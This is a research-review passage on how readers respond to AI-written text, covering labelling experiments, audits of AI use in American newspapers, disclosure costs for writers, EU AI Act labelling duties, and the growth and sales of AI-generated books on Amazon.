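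The subject of the news matters too. In Simon and colleagues' 2024 survey, people were more comfortable with AI in arts and lifestyle news than in politics and international affairs. The broadcasting trade site IBC reported similar results from that year's Digital News Report. In that survey, 52% of Americans and 63% of people in the UK were uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, and suspicion was greatest for subjects like politics and war. This is what you would expect from readers who worry about errors, since a mistake in a restaurant listing usually does less harm than one in a report on a war.

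### What a label does to belief in news

These answers are about AI news in general, while experiments with real texts show how readers respond to a label on a particular story.

In one of the best-known results, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. The comfort figures give a rough measure of how much that assumption matters. Only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 43% when a journalist writes the story and uses AI to tidy it, and 21% when AI writes it and an editor looks it over. More precise labels should therefore help newspapers that use AI lightly, and do much less for those that use it to write.

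Promising human oversight may not reassure many people, especially those who most distrust the news. Only 33% of the six-country sample thought that editors always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it.

Toff and Simon tested both trust and belief, and found that disclosing AI use in journalism lowered trust. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a disclosure notice below a BBC-style article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points.

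In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight Weibo-style posts about food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate, based on articles from an official Chinese site that debunks science rumours, and four repeated the rumours as if they were true. Each of 433 people rated the credibility of all eight from 1 to 5. The survey software decided at random whether each post carried a red notice at the top warning that AI had generated it.

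The label made accurate posts about 0.21 points less credible, close to Wang and colleagues' result, but it made false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang's coefficients imply a rise of about 0.7 points (0.922 − 0.209) if the larger number is the interaction term, as its size suggests. A regulator who required the label to protect people from false health advice would then make the problem worse.

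Lin and Zhang think the label makes a text seem objective, which helps a bare false claim, but also cold, which hurts a careful explanation. They didn't measure either impression. Another possible explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. In a pretest, they had kept only false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 and accurate ones that scored above 3.5, so anything that made readers less certain or less attentive would pull the scores of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale.

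That explanation is incomplete, because the credibility of the false posts changed about three times as much as that of the accurate ones. The label may also have added some credibility to every post, which is plausible in China, where Lin and Zhang describe attitudes to AI as warmer than in the West. Among participants with more negative views of AI, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more and raised that of false posts about food less. Their views made no detectable difference to the label's effect on false posts about disease.

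The experiment used only four false posts, all written by GPT-4 and without a username or publisher, and Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study that found the same pattern. The result is reason enough to test labels on false stories as well as true ones, but it is too early to expect the same pattern on a newspaper's website.

The wider evidence on AI-written misinformation is less dramatic. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a pooled analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, covering 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. Labels modestly lowered credibility on average, but their effects varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Giving people correct information before they saw the false claim worked most consistently.

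Without a label, readers have little to help them tell AI-written news from human-written news. Loth and colleagues found that participants couldn't reliably do so for any of the six models tested, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. People who said they knew the subject did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.35), while political views made no difference. Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy falls after about 30 articles, but participants made only about two judgements each on average, so very few can have judged that many.

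### What newspapers publish

If readers can't recognize AI writing and newspapers don't disclose it, people read most AI news without knowing it. The best evidence of how common AI news is comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). They used an AI detector called Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

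These estimates depend on Pangram, a detector made by a company that employs some of the researchers. In a sensible check, they ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged in 2025 would be false alarms. In a test sample, a rival program, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI" verdicts, probably because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. Even if Pangram were wrong every time GPTZero didn't match its "AI" verdict, the share of articles with AI text would still be around 7%.

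AI text appeared in 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% of articles in smaller ones. It appeared in 8% of English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Translation could explain some of that difference, but when Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 English articles, the detector became less likely to flag them. The table shows the rates for some subjects.

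| Subject | AI use detected |
|---|---|
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |

This is roughly the order readers would choose, with AI writing about the weather and people covering wars. Health is the exception, since errors in health stories can hurt people. Individual owners also depart from the pattern. Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather stories and tells readers so, while Boone Newsmedia used it across many subjects, including in 56% of its lifestyle articles.

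AI text appears to be more common in opinion pieces than in news at the big national papers. In summer 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were by guest contributors such as politicians and executives, and almost none were by veteran columnists. People read a senator's op-ed to find out what the senator thinks, so, as with JT's post about remote work, they would probably mind a lot if they knew that AI had written the whole thing.

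Readers mostly don't know when an article used AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI under certain conditions, two had one that banned it, and 186 had no public policy. If seven in 200 is typical, about one American newspaper article in 300 used AI and said so. Simon reports that 24% of people in the nine-country survey had seen an AI label in the past week. Both figures can be right, because someone who reads dozens of stories a week in several outlets needs to notice only one label.

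The audit also bears on whether readers are right to be suspicious. Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the articles classified as AI-generated and in five of those classified as human-written. The errors included made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

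By comparison, the drop of 0.16 or 0.21 points in the label experiments looks small. On these numbers, a reader who trusted an AI-labelled story a little less would have been making a sound guess. But AI articles were concentrated at small papers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes, so staffing may explain some of the difference. The articles also came from the tools of summer 2025, used with whatever care each newsroom took, so the rate for current models could be much lower.

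### Cases from the audit and elsewhere

Russell and colleagues describe one outlet in their audit, the Argonaut, as entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters and no disclosure of AI use. They could find no details about any of its staff, and the detector flagged every article by the invented reporters. This is the clearest failure of accountability in the audit, because readers would have nobody to complain to.

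The detector also flagged answers in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that many newspapers carry. People write to it with personal problems and expect a reply from Annie. The experiments on messages of comfort suggest that they would feel cheated if they learned that an AI had replied. People who only read the column may mind less.

In a third case, a newspaper may have published AI text without knowing it. Pangram judged an article in the Calexico Chronicle to be human-written except for a quotation, which an official or press office had probably produced with AI and sent to the reporter. Under most disclosure rules the paper would have done nothing wrong, but its readers would have taken the quotation for a person's own words.

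The audit measured articles, not audiences, so it can't show whether any of these outlets lost readers. The evidence of consequences is better where the problem was a visible mistake. The Reuters Institute's 2025 report notes that Apple had to withdraw its AI summaries of news alerts after well-publicised errors. The feature ended because of those errors, since users already knew that their phones were condensing the headlines.

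Other publishers have used AI openly for routine stories without that kind of trouble. The German tabloid Express.de has published more than 1,500 stories under the name of an AI bot, Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence. These make up about 10% of the stories its readers open. That is decent evidence that people will read AI-written tabloid news, though some readers may think Klara is a person.

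### Which news text readers accept

Simon and colleagues asked about specific newsroom tasks, supposing AI did most of the work with some human oversight. These were the 2025 answers.

| Task | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translation | 53% |
| Making charts and infographics | 47% |
| Writing a headline | 41% |
| Researching a story | 38% |
| Writing the text of an article | 33% |
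| Rewriting an article for different people | 30% |
| Creating a realistic image when there is no photograph | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

People are mostly comfortable with AI changing the form of reporting a journalist has already done. They are least comfortable when AI stands in for a witness, as with an invented photograph, or for the journalist, as with an artificial author. Two answers don't fit this pattern. More people accept AI researching a story than writing it, although research is where the worst errors would get in. And rewriting an article for different people scores only 30%, although it starts from finished reporting. Perhaps people dislike the idea of their neighbours reading a different version of the news. But in India, adapting articles to different reading levels was the most popular of the eight AI features offered in the Reuters Institute's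 2025 survey.

Translation is the safest use of AI for a publisher because most readers are comfortable with it and it gives them articles they couldn't otherwise read. Interest is highest in countries with a small population and their own language where people follow a lot of foreign news, such as Finland.

Summaries are nearly as safe if they are accurate. In the 2025 Digital News Report they attracted more interest than any other feature, but still from only 27% of people. Translation interested 24%, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news interested 18%. In the nine-country survey, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary in the past week. A summary also sits above the full article, so doubtful readers can check it. An alert on a locked phone appears without the article, which may be part of why Apple's mistakes did so much damage.

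The surveys didn't ask about match results, share prices or listings, so the case for using AI to write them is indirect. They have much in common with weather reports, where newspapers already use AI most, so people should accept AI here as readily as anywhere. A longer match report is different because it includes opinions, such as whether the home side deserved to win, as well as facts like the score that can come from a database.

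Most people still want a journalist to write complete articles about politics, crime or war, and three years of surveys show no sign of that changing. Readers probably feel the same way about advice columns and opinion pieces, since they want to know what a particular person thinks.

People's use of AI outside newspapers complicates this. Simon reports that 57% of people in the nine countries had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, mostly from search engines, and that 9% of people in the six original countries now get news from AI every week, up from 3% in 2024. Among weekly users in the nine countries, 72% trust the answers. In the 2026 Digital News Report, by contrast, only 20% of the general public trusted chatbots' answers about the news, and in the UK only 6%. The users chose to use AI, so their greater trust isn't surprising. But when Simon and his colleagues asked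 people why they use AI, 64% said it was faster and easier, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources.

A person can be uncomfortable with AI-made news and still read an AI summary because it's quick. The 12% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many people would read free, convenient AI news. It may be a better guide to how they would feel about a newspaper they pay for, where a journalist's work is a large part of what they think they are buying.

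## How audiences find out, and why writers hide AI use

An AI label can lower a rating only if readers believe that the writer used AI. In an experiment, the researchers tell them. Outside experiments, readers may learn it from the writer, from a label that a platform or a law requires, or from someone who exposes the writer. Otherwise they have to guess from the text, as readers of American newspapers often do, because those papers rarely disclose AI use.

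### Readers who suspect nothing

Most people don't seem to suspect that a text was written by AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, the email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four emails.

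One group of participants read that Alex had written every word, a second that a chatbot had generated the whole message, and a third that either could be true. The fourth group read nothing about AI, and the invitation to the study hadn't mentioned it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence. The scores below are in standard deviations, with 0 as the average across all participants.

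| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote the email | −0.94 |

People who didn't know how the email was written rated Alex as highly as people who knew Alex had written it. The penalty for known AI use was very large (Cohen's d = 1.69), about seven times the average in the creative-writing experiments. As with JT's post about remote work, this figure measures the effect on the writer's reputation, not the quality of the prose.

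In the previous two weeks, 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. They underestimated how many other people did the same, guessing that 42% of Americans and 34% of their own friends, relatives and colleagues had ever done so.

The third group's scores give a rough measure of how suspicious people are once someone raises the possibility. Suppose an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the other two, with the weight $p$ equal to the chance that a chatbot wrote the email:

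$$p = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 - (-0.94)} \approx 0.19$$

Readers therefore behaved as if the chance was about one in five. This estimate depends on the weighted-average assumption, and some people may have suspected AI more strongly but given Alex the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and Molnar collected their data in November 2024, so readers may be warier now.

Readers who know the source may soon forget it. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, had 101 German speakers read 84 trivia statements as if preparing for a pub quiz. Each statement appeared on a mock-up of one of six websites, three with AI-written content (such as chatbots) and three with human-written content (such as online encyclopedias). In a surprise test, participants saw the statements again, mixed with 42 new ones, and had to name the site each had come from.

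People who name the wrong source may still remember whether it was an AI. Someone who forgets that a fact came from ChatGPT, but remembers that it came from an AI, should guess another AI site rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this kind of memory from lucky guesses. They estimated that people had a 12% chance of remembering that a statement came from a human site, and a 0% chance of remembering that it came from an AI site.

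Participants recognised the statements well but hardly remembered the individual sites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. A pub quiz gives people little reason to care where a fact came from, and Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more noticeable. But if the result holds for news, a reader could discount a claim while looking at its AI label, then remember the claim a week later without the label.

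### Guessing from the style

Some readers come to suspect AI use on their own. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. He had GPT-5.2 score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a blind check by hand agreed with the model on 49 of 50 reviews.

| Category | Critical reviews alleging AI authorship |
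|---|---|
| Generative AI | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
| Gardening | 5.7% (8 of 141) |
| Computer security | 5.4% (6 of 111) |
| American history | 0.8% (1 of 130) |
| All eight categories | 4.4% (38 of 863) |

These are shares of the most prominent complaints, since Dibia collected extra one-star reviews and Amazon sorts reviews by how helpful other readers found them. The share among all reviews must be much lower. All 13 accusations in the generative AI category concerned just three books, so the 35.1% is weak evidence about the category as a whole.

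Dibia distinguishes two patterns of suspicion. In ambient suspicion, a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" as an insult for writing that seems formulaic. Two of these reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In corroborated suspicion, several reviewers independently accuse the same book and cite evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or pictures that look AI-made. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers cited such evidence for four of them.

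Corroborated suspicion deserves more weight, because readers can notice that an author has no traceable existence without being good judges of prose. Most accusations had a weaker basis. Of the 36 that Dibia could classify, eight rested mainly on prose style, seven on shallow content and seven on nothing. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while the frequent ChatGPT users who were so good at detecting AI articles took flawless grammar as one, so counting both signs would put almost every writer under suspicion.

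The subject of a book also affects whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also alleged that AI wrote the book when it was in one of the AI categories, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Part of that gap may reflect real AI use, since books about AI could well contain more AI text.

The accusations did not visibly hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the rest, and the most-accused book still averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists.

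Other readers refuse to read the text and reply "ai;dr", short for "AI; didn't read", which adapts the older "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). According to *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026), a user of the social network Mastodon proposed the term as a joke in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer used it in reply to a long public resignation letter from a safety researcher at Anthropic. Two days later, a blog post with the term as its title reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The blogger asked why anyone should bother to read what someone else couldn't be bothered to write.

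These readers also apply the effort heuristic, but before they finish the text, and sometimes before they start it. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

A reader who dismisses a text this way may be wrong about it. The usual clues include words like "delve", dashes and tidy lists of three. Wikipedia's editors keep a catalogue of such signs but, as Furze notes, they warn that none of them proves anything, because the models learned them all from human writing. The signs do work on large collections of text. Researchers who studied 15 million biomedical abstracts estimated that at least 13.5% of those from 2024 had been processed with a language model, but they caution against using the pattern to judge a single text.

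Even when a phrase is three times as common in AI text as in human text, most articles containing it can be human-written. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 articles, and that the phrase appears in 30% of the AI articles and 10% of the human ones. It then appears in 60 AI articles and 80 human ones, so a reader who calls every article containing it AI-written will be wrong 80 times out of 140.

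The risk of a false accusation probably isn't spread evenly. Furze cites Guardian reporting that outsourced Nigerian workers gave feedback on early models, and that their business English helped shape the models' vocabulary. If so, some people who learned that English long before ChatGPT will sound like a chatbot to readers elsewhere. People who write about AI face a similar problem because of their subject. Furze also thinks an author can do little to win readers back after an accusation, and a human author usually can't prove that it's false.

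### What disclosure costs the writer

Writers who disclose using AI usually lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments on people and companies that disclosed using AI, and trust fell in every one. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

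Trust fell even when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Participants who often used AI themselves also lost trust, and a favourable view of technology reduced the loss only slightly. These results are less hopeful than those for the email about remote work, where AI help did no detectable harm to JT.

According to Glessmer's (2025) notes on the research, people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than they trusted an AI working alone, so dislike of AI can't fully explain the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann think that readers expect human effort in written and creative work, so a person who admits to using AI seems to be breaking the rules of the job. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they report that disclosure made someone's way of working seem less typical, less committed and less authentic.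 The evidence that these impressions reduce trust comes from mediation statistics, so this explanation is less certain than the fall in trust itself.

Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. Disclosure also lowered trust, even when it was compulsory. Participants most trusted people who disclosed nothing and were not exposed. Outside the laboratory, that group includes both writers who don't use AI and people who use it without saying so.

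A strong reputation doesn't protect a creator either. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment that Carnevale ran with Benegal and Vincent, in which participants heard a short piece of video game music. They believed that the composer was either Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for his film scores, or a first-year music student. Both reputations suffered when participants learned that the composer had collaborated with AI, though they assumed that Zimmer had relied on it less than the student had.

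The other experiment was about an employee of an advertising agency with a reputation for creativity. The employee either disclosed using AI for creative work, mentioned using it only for administrative tasks, declared that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences, or didn't mention AI. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation, and denying it was no better than saying nothing about AI.

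The denial result fits what Zhu and Molnar found. If people already assume that a person did the work, a denial gives them no new information. This employee also started with a strong reputation, which left little room for improvement, and nobody had accused them. A denial could matter more for a writer readers already suspect. Neither experiment used a piece of writing, though the one about the advertising agency comes close.

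Readers and writers also disagree about when disclosure is necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, had 727 people consider various writing situations as either the reader or the writer. Readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure was necessary. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less, so writers may be least inclined to mention AI use in the cases readers most want to know about. How much effort the writer had put in made no significant difference, which is surprising given the complaint behind "ai;dr".

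Carnevale cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools, often because they feared that colleagues would think them lazy or incompetent. Fang and colleagues describe an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers acknowledge an AI's contribution less often than a human collaborator's.

### When hiding pays

A writer who uses AI and cares only about the consequences for herself faces a simple comparison. Disclosure has a cost $D$ that she is sure to pay. Exposure has a larger cost $E$, but she pays it only if someone finds out, which happens with probability $p$. Hiding pays on average when

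$$p \times E < D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{D}{E}$$

A hypothetical freelance copywriter uses AI to write product descriptions for one client. If she discloses this, she loses €200 of work over the year. If she hides it and the client finds out, she loses €1,000. On average, she therefore loses less by hiding it as long as the chance of exposure during the year is below 200/1,000, or 20%.

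That chance grows with the number of texts. If each text has a 2% chance of revealing her AI use, the chance that at least one of $n$ texts does is $1 - 0.98^n$. With 10 texts it is 18%, so hiding costs her €183 on average, slightly less than the €200 cost of disclosing. With 20 texts it is 33%, and hiding costs €332 on average. Disclosing still costs €200, assuming the client needs to learn about the AI only once.

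The research shows that $E$ is larger than $D$, but whether hiding AI use benefits a writer depends on how much larger. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, hiding would be the better choice until the chance of exposure reached one half. For a writer with ordinary readers, the chance is probably far below that, since most people can't recognise AI text and don't suspect it unless someone brings it up. Concealment then loses less trust on average, even though Schilke and Reimann are right that getting caught is the worst outcome.

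The answer could change if $p$ rises. Frequent users of AI are much better at spotting it, so $p$ should rise as more readers become frequent users. Employers can also raise it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann write that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a compulsory disclosure policy if the employer enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. But detectors raise some false alarms, so this enforcement would also harm some honest writers.

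The alternative is to lower $D$. Schilke and Reimann suggest building workplaces where using AI seems normal and legitimate. One writer can't do this alone, because each colleague who hides AI use makes those who admit it look more unusual.

The inequality also leaves out the reader's interest in knowing who wrote the text. Someone who pays for a personal essay, or forgives a friend after a moving apology, has that interest whether or not the writer is likely to get caught.

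### What platforms and laws require

Readers don't always see disclosures of AI use. Dibia notes that since 2023 Amazon has required authors who self-publish through it to declare AI-generated content, but it doesn't show those declarations to shoppers.

The labels that do reach readers may be too vague. In *Understanding AI transparency*, a research review for a group advising the EU, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) concluded that the misunderstanding Altay and Gilardi found with headlines is common with generic "AI-generated" labels. This gives writers who used AI only to fix their grammar another reason to hide that they used it. Helberger and colleagues recommend labels that show whether AI generated or edited the text and describe any human oversight.

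The most important law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. *You Talkin' to Me?*, by the international law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the article as four obligations. Only two of them affect writing much.

One duty falls on the companies that provide AI systems, which must mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems launched before 2 August, while newer systems had to comply from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems. In August, Anthropic set out how it will mark text written by its model Claude, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

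Ordinary readers can't see these marks without a detection program, so the marks don't work as labels. But they could make exposure more likely, and so raise $p$, for anyone who pastes a chatbot's answer unchanged. Heavy rewriting would probably weaken a mark that depends on word choice.

The other duty falls on whoever publishes the text, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* summarises it as an obligation to disclose clearly when AI has generated text on matters of public interest. But the Act exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written story therefore doesn't have to label it. An outlet like the Argonaut, with invented reporters and no sign of an editor, would have to label its AI-written stories if it published in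 the EU.

The duty doesn't cover novels, poems or most product descriptions because they don't inform the public about matters of public interest. It doesn't cover private messages either, since the Act doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

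New York's law on AI in advertising has even less effect on writing. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* explains that an ad running in the state must disclose any synthetic performer who appears to be a real person. The rule covers faces and voices, so a company can publish AI-written copy there without a label. The firm also warns that a disclosure doesn't excuse a misleading ad. For example, a video in which an AI-generated "customer" describes her experience with a product could still deceive people who overlook the small print.

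Most AI text that people read will therefore carry no visible label, even in the EU. The law mainly applies to unedited text on public affairs, while labels affect a writer's reputation most when they appear on personal messages and opinions.

### Certificates for human writing

Some organisations offer a label for human writing. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors register a book, attest that a person wrote it, and may then display the mark. The scheme allows minor uses of AI such as spell-checking.

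There seems to be no published test of whether the mark helps sell books, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments with simpler statements that a person wrote the text. In Carnevale's experiment, the employee gained nothing by denying AI use. Zhu and Molnar's participants rated Alex no higher when they knew that Alex had written every word than when they knew nothing about how the text was written. In Zhang and Gosline's experiment, however, labeling marketing copy as human-written raised willingness to pay.

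A certificate of human authorship is probably more useful where readers are already suspicious. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, raising the possibility that Alex had used AI lowered Alex's score from 0.43 to 0.13, but readers who were certain that Alex wrote the email gave a score of 0.39. A mark that readers believed could restore most of what a writer loses to suspicion. It might be most useful to people who write books about AI, because critics are quick to accuse them of using a chatbot.

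A human-authorship mark is hard for suspicious readers to believe because it depends on the author's word, and an author who is willing to hide AI use can sign the same form. Being caught is worse for an author who has also lied in writing, which should deter some people, but only if they think someone might find out.

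## Whether AI text is replacing human writing in the market

AI text substitutes for human writing when a buyer or publisher uses it where they would otherwise have paid a writer, and the audience stays. A shop that generates ads for 10,000 keywords hasn't replaced anyone if it would never have hired a copywriter to write them. If a magazine replaces its columnists with AI and then loses its subscribers, the AI columns weren't a substitute for the human ones.

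### When switching pays

Suppose a human-written text would earn a publisher a certain amount before the writer's fee. Whether AI text would leave the publisher better off depends on four quantities, each expressed as a fraction:

- $q$ is the blind quality difference, meaning how much more the AI text would earn if no reader knew who wrote it (negative if it would earn less).
- $b$ is the share of readers who believe that the text is AI-made.
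- $L$ is the share of their spending that those readers withdraw.
- $c$ is the cost saved, as a share of what the human text would earn.

Switching breaks even when the two sides of this condition are equal, and pays when

$$q + c > b \times L$$

(The formula ignores the product of $q$ and $bL$, which is tiny unless both are large.) Earnings fall unless $q$ is at least as large as $bL$. So a publisher can profit from AI text that drives some of the audience away, if the text saves enough money.

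The numbers in these two cases are invented.

| | Product description | Literary novel |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings with a human writer, before the fee | €400 | €100,000 |
| Cost saved | €38 (9.5%) | €20,000 (20%) |
| Blind quality difference | 0 | 0 |
| Readers who believe AI wrote it | 10% | 90% |
| Loss among those readers | 6% | 40% |
| Gain or loss from switching | +€35.60 | −€16,000 |

In the first case, the shop would save €38 and lose only €24, even if every shopper believed that AI wrote the description. The saving outweighs the loss because the page earns so little. On a page that earns €100,000 a year, €38 hardly matters, and a text that sells 1% more is worth €1,000. There, the difference in quality in blind comparisons would matter most, and the shop should use whichever version sells better.

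The novel example generously assumes that the AI's book is as good as the author's. Literary novelists give interviews and appear at festivals, so most readers would find out that an AI wrote the book. Profitability then depends on how much those readers cut their spending, and the publisher breaks even if they cut it by 22% (0.20 / 0.90). The AI novel would be profitable if they cut it by only a sixth, the upper limit from Abel and Johnson's story experiment, but people choosing a novel in a bookshop may react much more strongly than people already halfway through a story.

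The publisher could also lower $b$ by hiding the AI use, though this carries risks. According to *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. It was the first commercially published novel cancelled over AI allegations.

### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books on the site. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to over 300,000 by late 2025. The fastest growth was in non-fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, compared with about 1.3 times as many in literature and fiction.

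Amazon said that its internal figures did not show that level of growth but would not share them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). The number of ISBNs issued, another measure of new books, fell between 2023 and 2024, but many self-published e-books never get an ISBN, so that count could easily miss the increase.

Reimers and Waldfogel also ran Pangram's AI detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles. If AI caused all the growth, a tripling of releases would make two thirds of new books AI books. The detector's estimate for 2025 was close to that, at over 60%, and the two methods share few possible sources of error.

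The study measured quality by the number of ratings each book received, which tracks sales closely, and adjusted for how long the book had been on sale. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower (4.22 against 4.46).

In eight narrow categories, AI books from 2023 received 89% fewer ratings than human books. Much of this gap reflects who uses AI, since newcomers and less successful authors were most likely to use it. When the researchers compared books by the same author, AI books received only about 35% fewer ratings. Both gaps had narrowed by 2025.

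Readers still gained a little from the influx of books. The table shows the increase in consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay.

| Year | New titles with AI text | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to 30% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | up to 45% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | over 60% | 7.2% |

The 2025 gain is between 3% and 10%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. It comes from having more moderately popular books. The 200 most popular new titles in each category and month were no better than before.

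The estimate compares all the books released in a year with the human ones alone, so it assumes that people would have written the same books without AI. It also treats every purchase as evidence of benefit, so a reader who enjoyed a book but would have refused it if she had known it was written with AI counts as better off.

### What AI novels sell

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily Amazon sales figures from a large publisher. They drew a random sample of self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles that had hardly sold. After obtaining the full text of 14,419 books, they ran Pangram's AI-text detector on each passage, grouped the books by the share of passages flagged, and compared sales up to 90 days after release.

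| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On these figures, the average book with substantial AI text sold just over half as many copies as the average book with none. This result depends little on the 25% cutoff. With a 50% cutoff, the AI group makes up 15.0% of books and 7.9% of sales.

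A few AI-heavy books did far better than the average. The most lucrative brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and eight such books under one author name brought in $1.7 million. By contrast, an author known as Coral Hart reportedly released over 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. AI-heavy books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

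Detector error is unlikely to explain these results, but it does put some novels in the wrong group. Pangram reports that this version wrongly flags 0.04% of human text and misses 0.14% of AI text. If a novel has 200 passages and the 0.04% rate applies to each, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage and be placed in the middle group. Hardly any would reach 25% unless something in an author's style repeatedly triggered the detector.

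AI text that detectors miss is a bigger worry. In the experiment with famous authors' styles, fine-tuning a model hid nearly all the AI excerpts from a detector, and dedicated writers can do the same. Dibia notes that detector accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. The best-disguised AI novels may therefore be in the "none" group. If they sell well, the true gap in sales is smaller than the table shows.

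### Whether AI books take money from human ones

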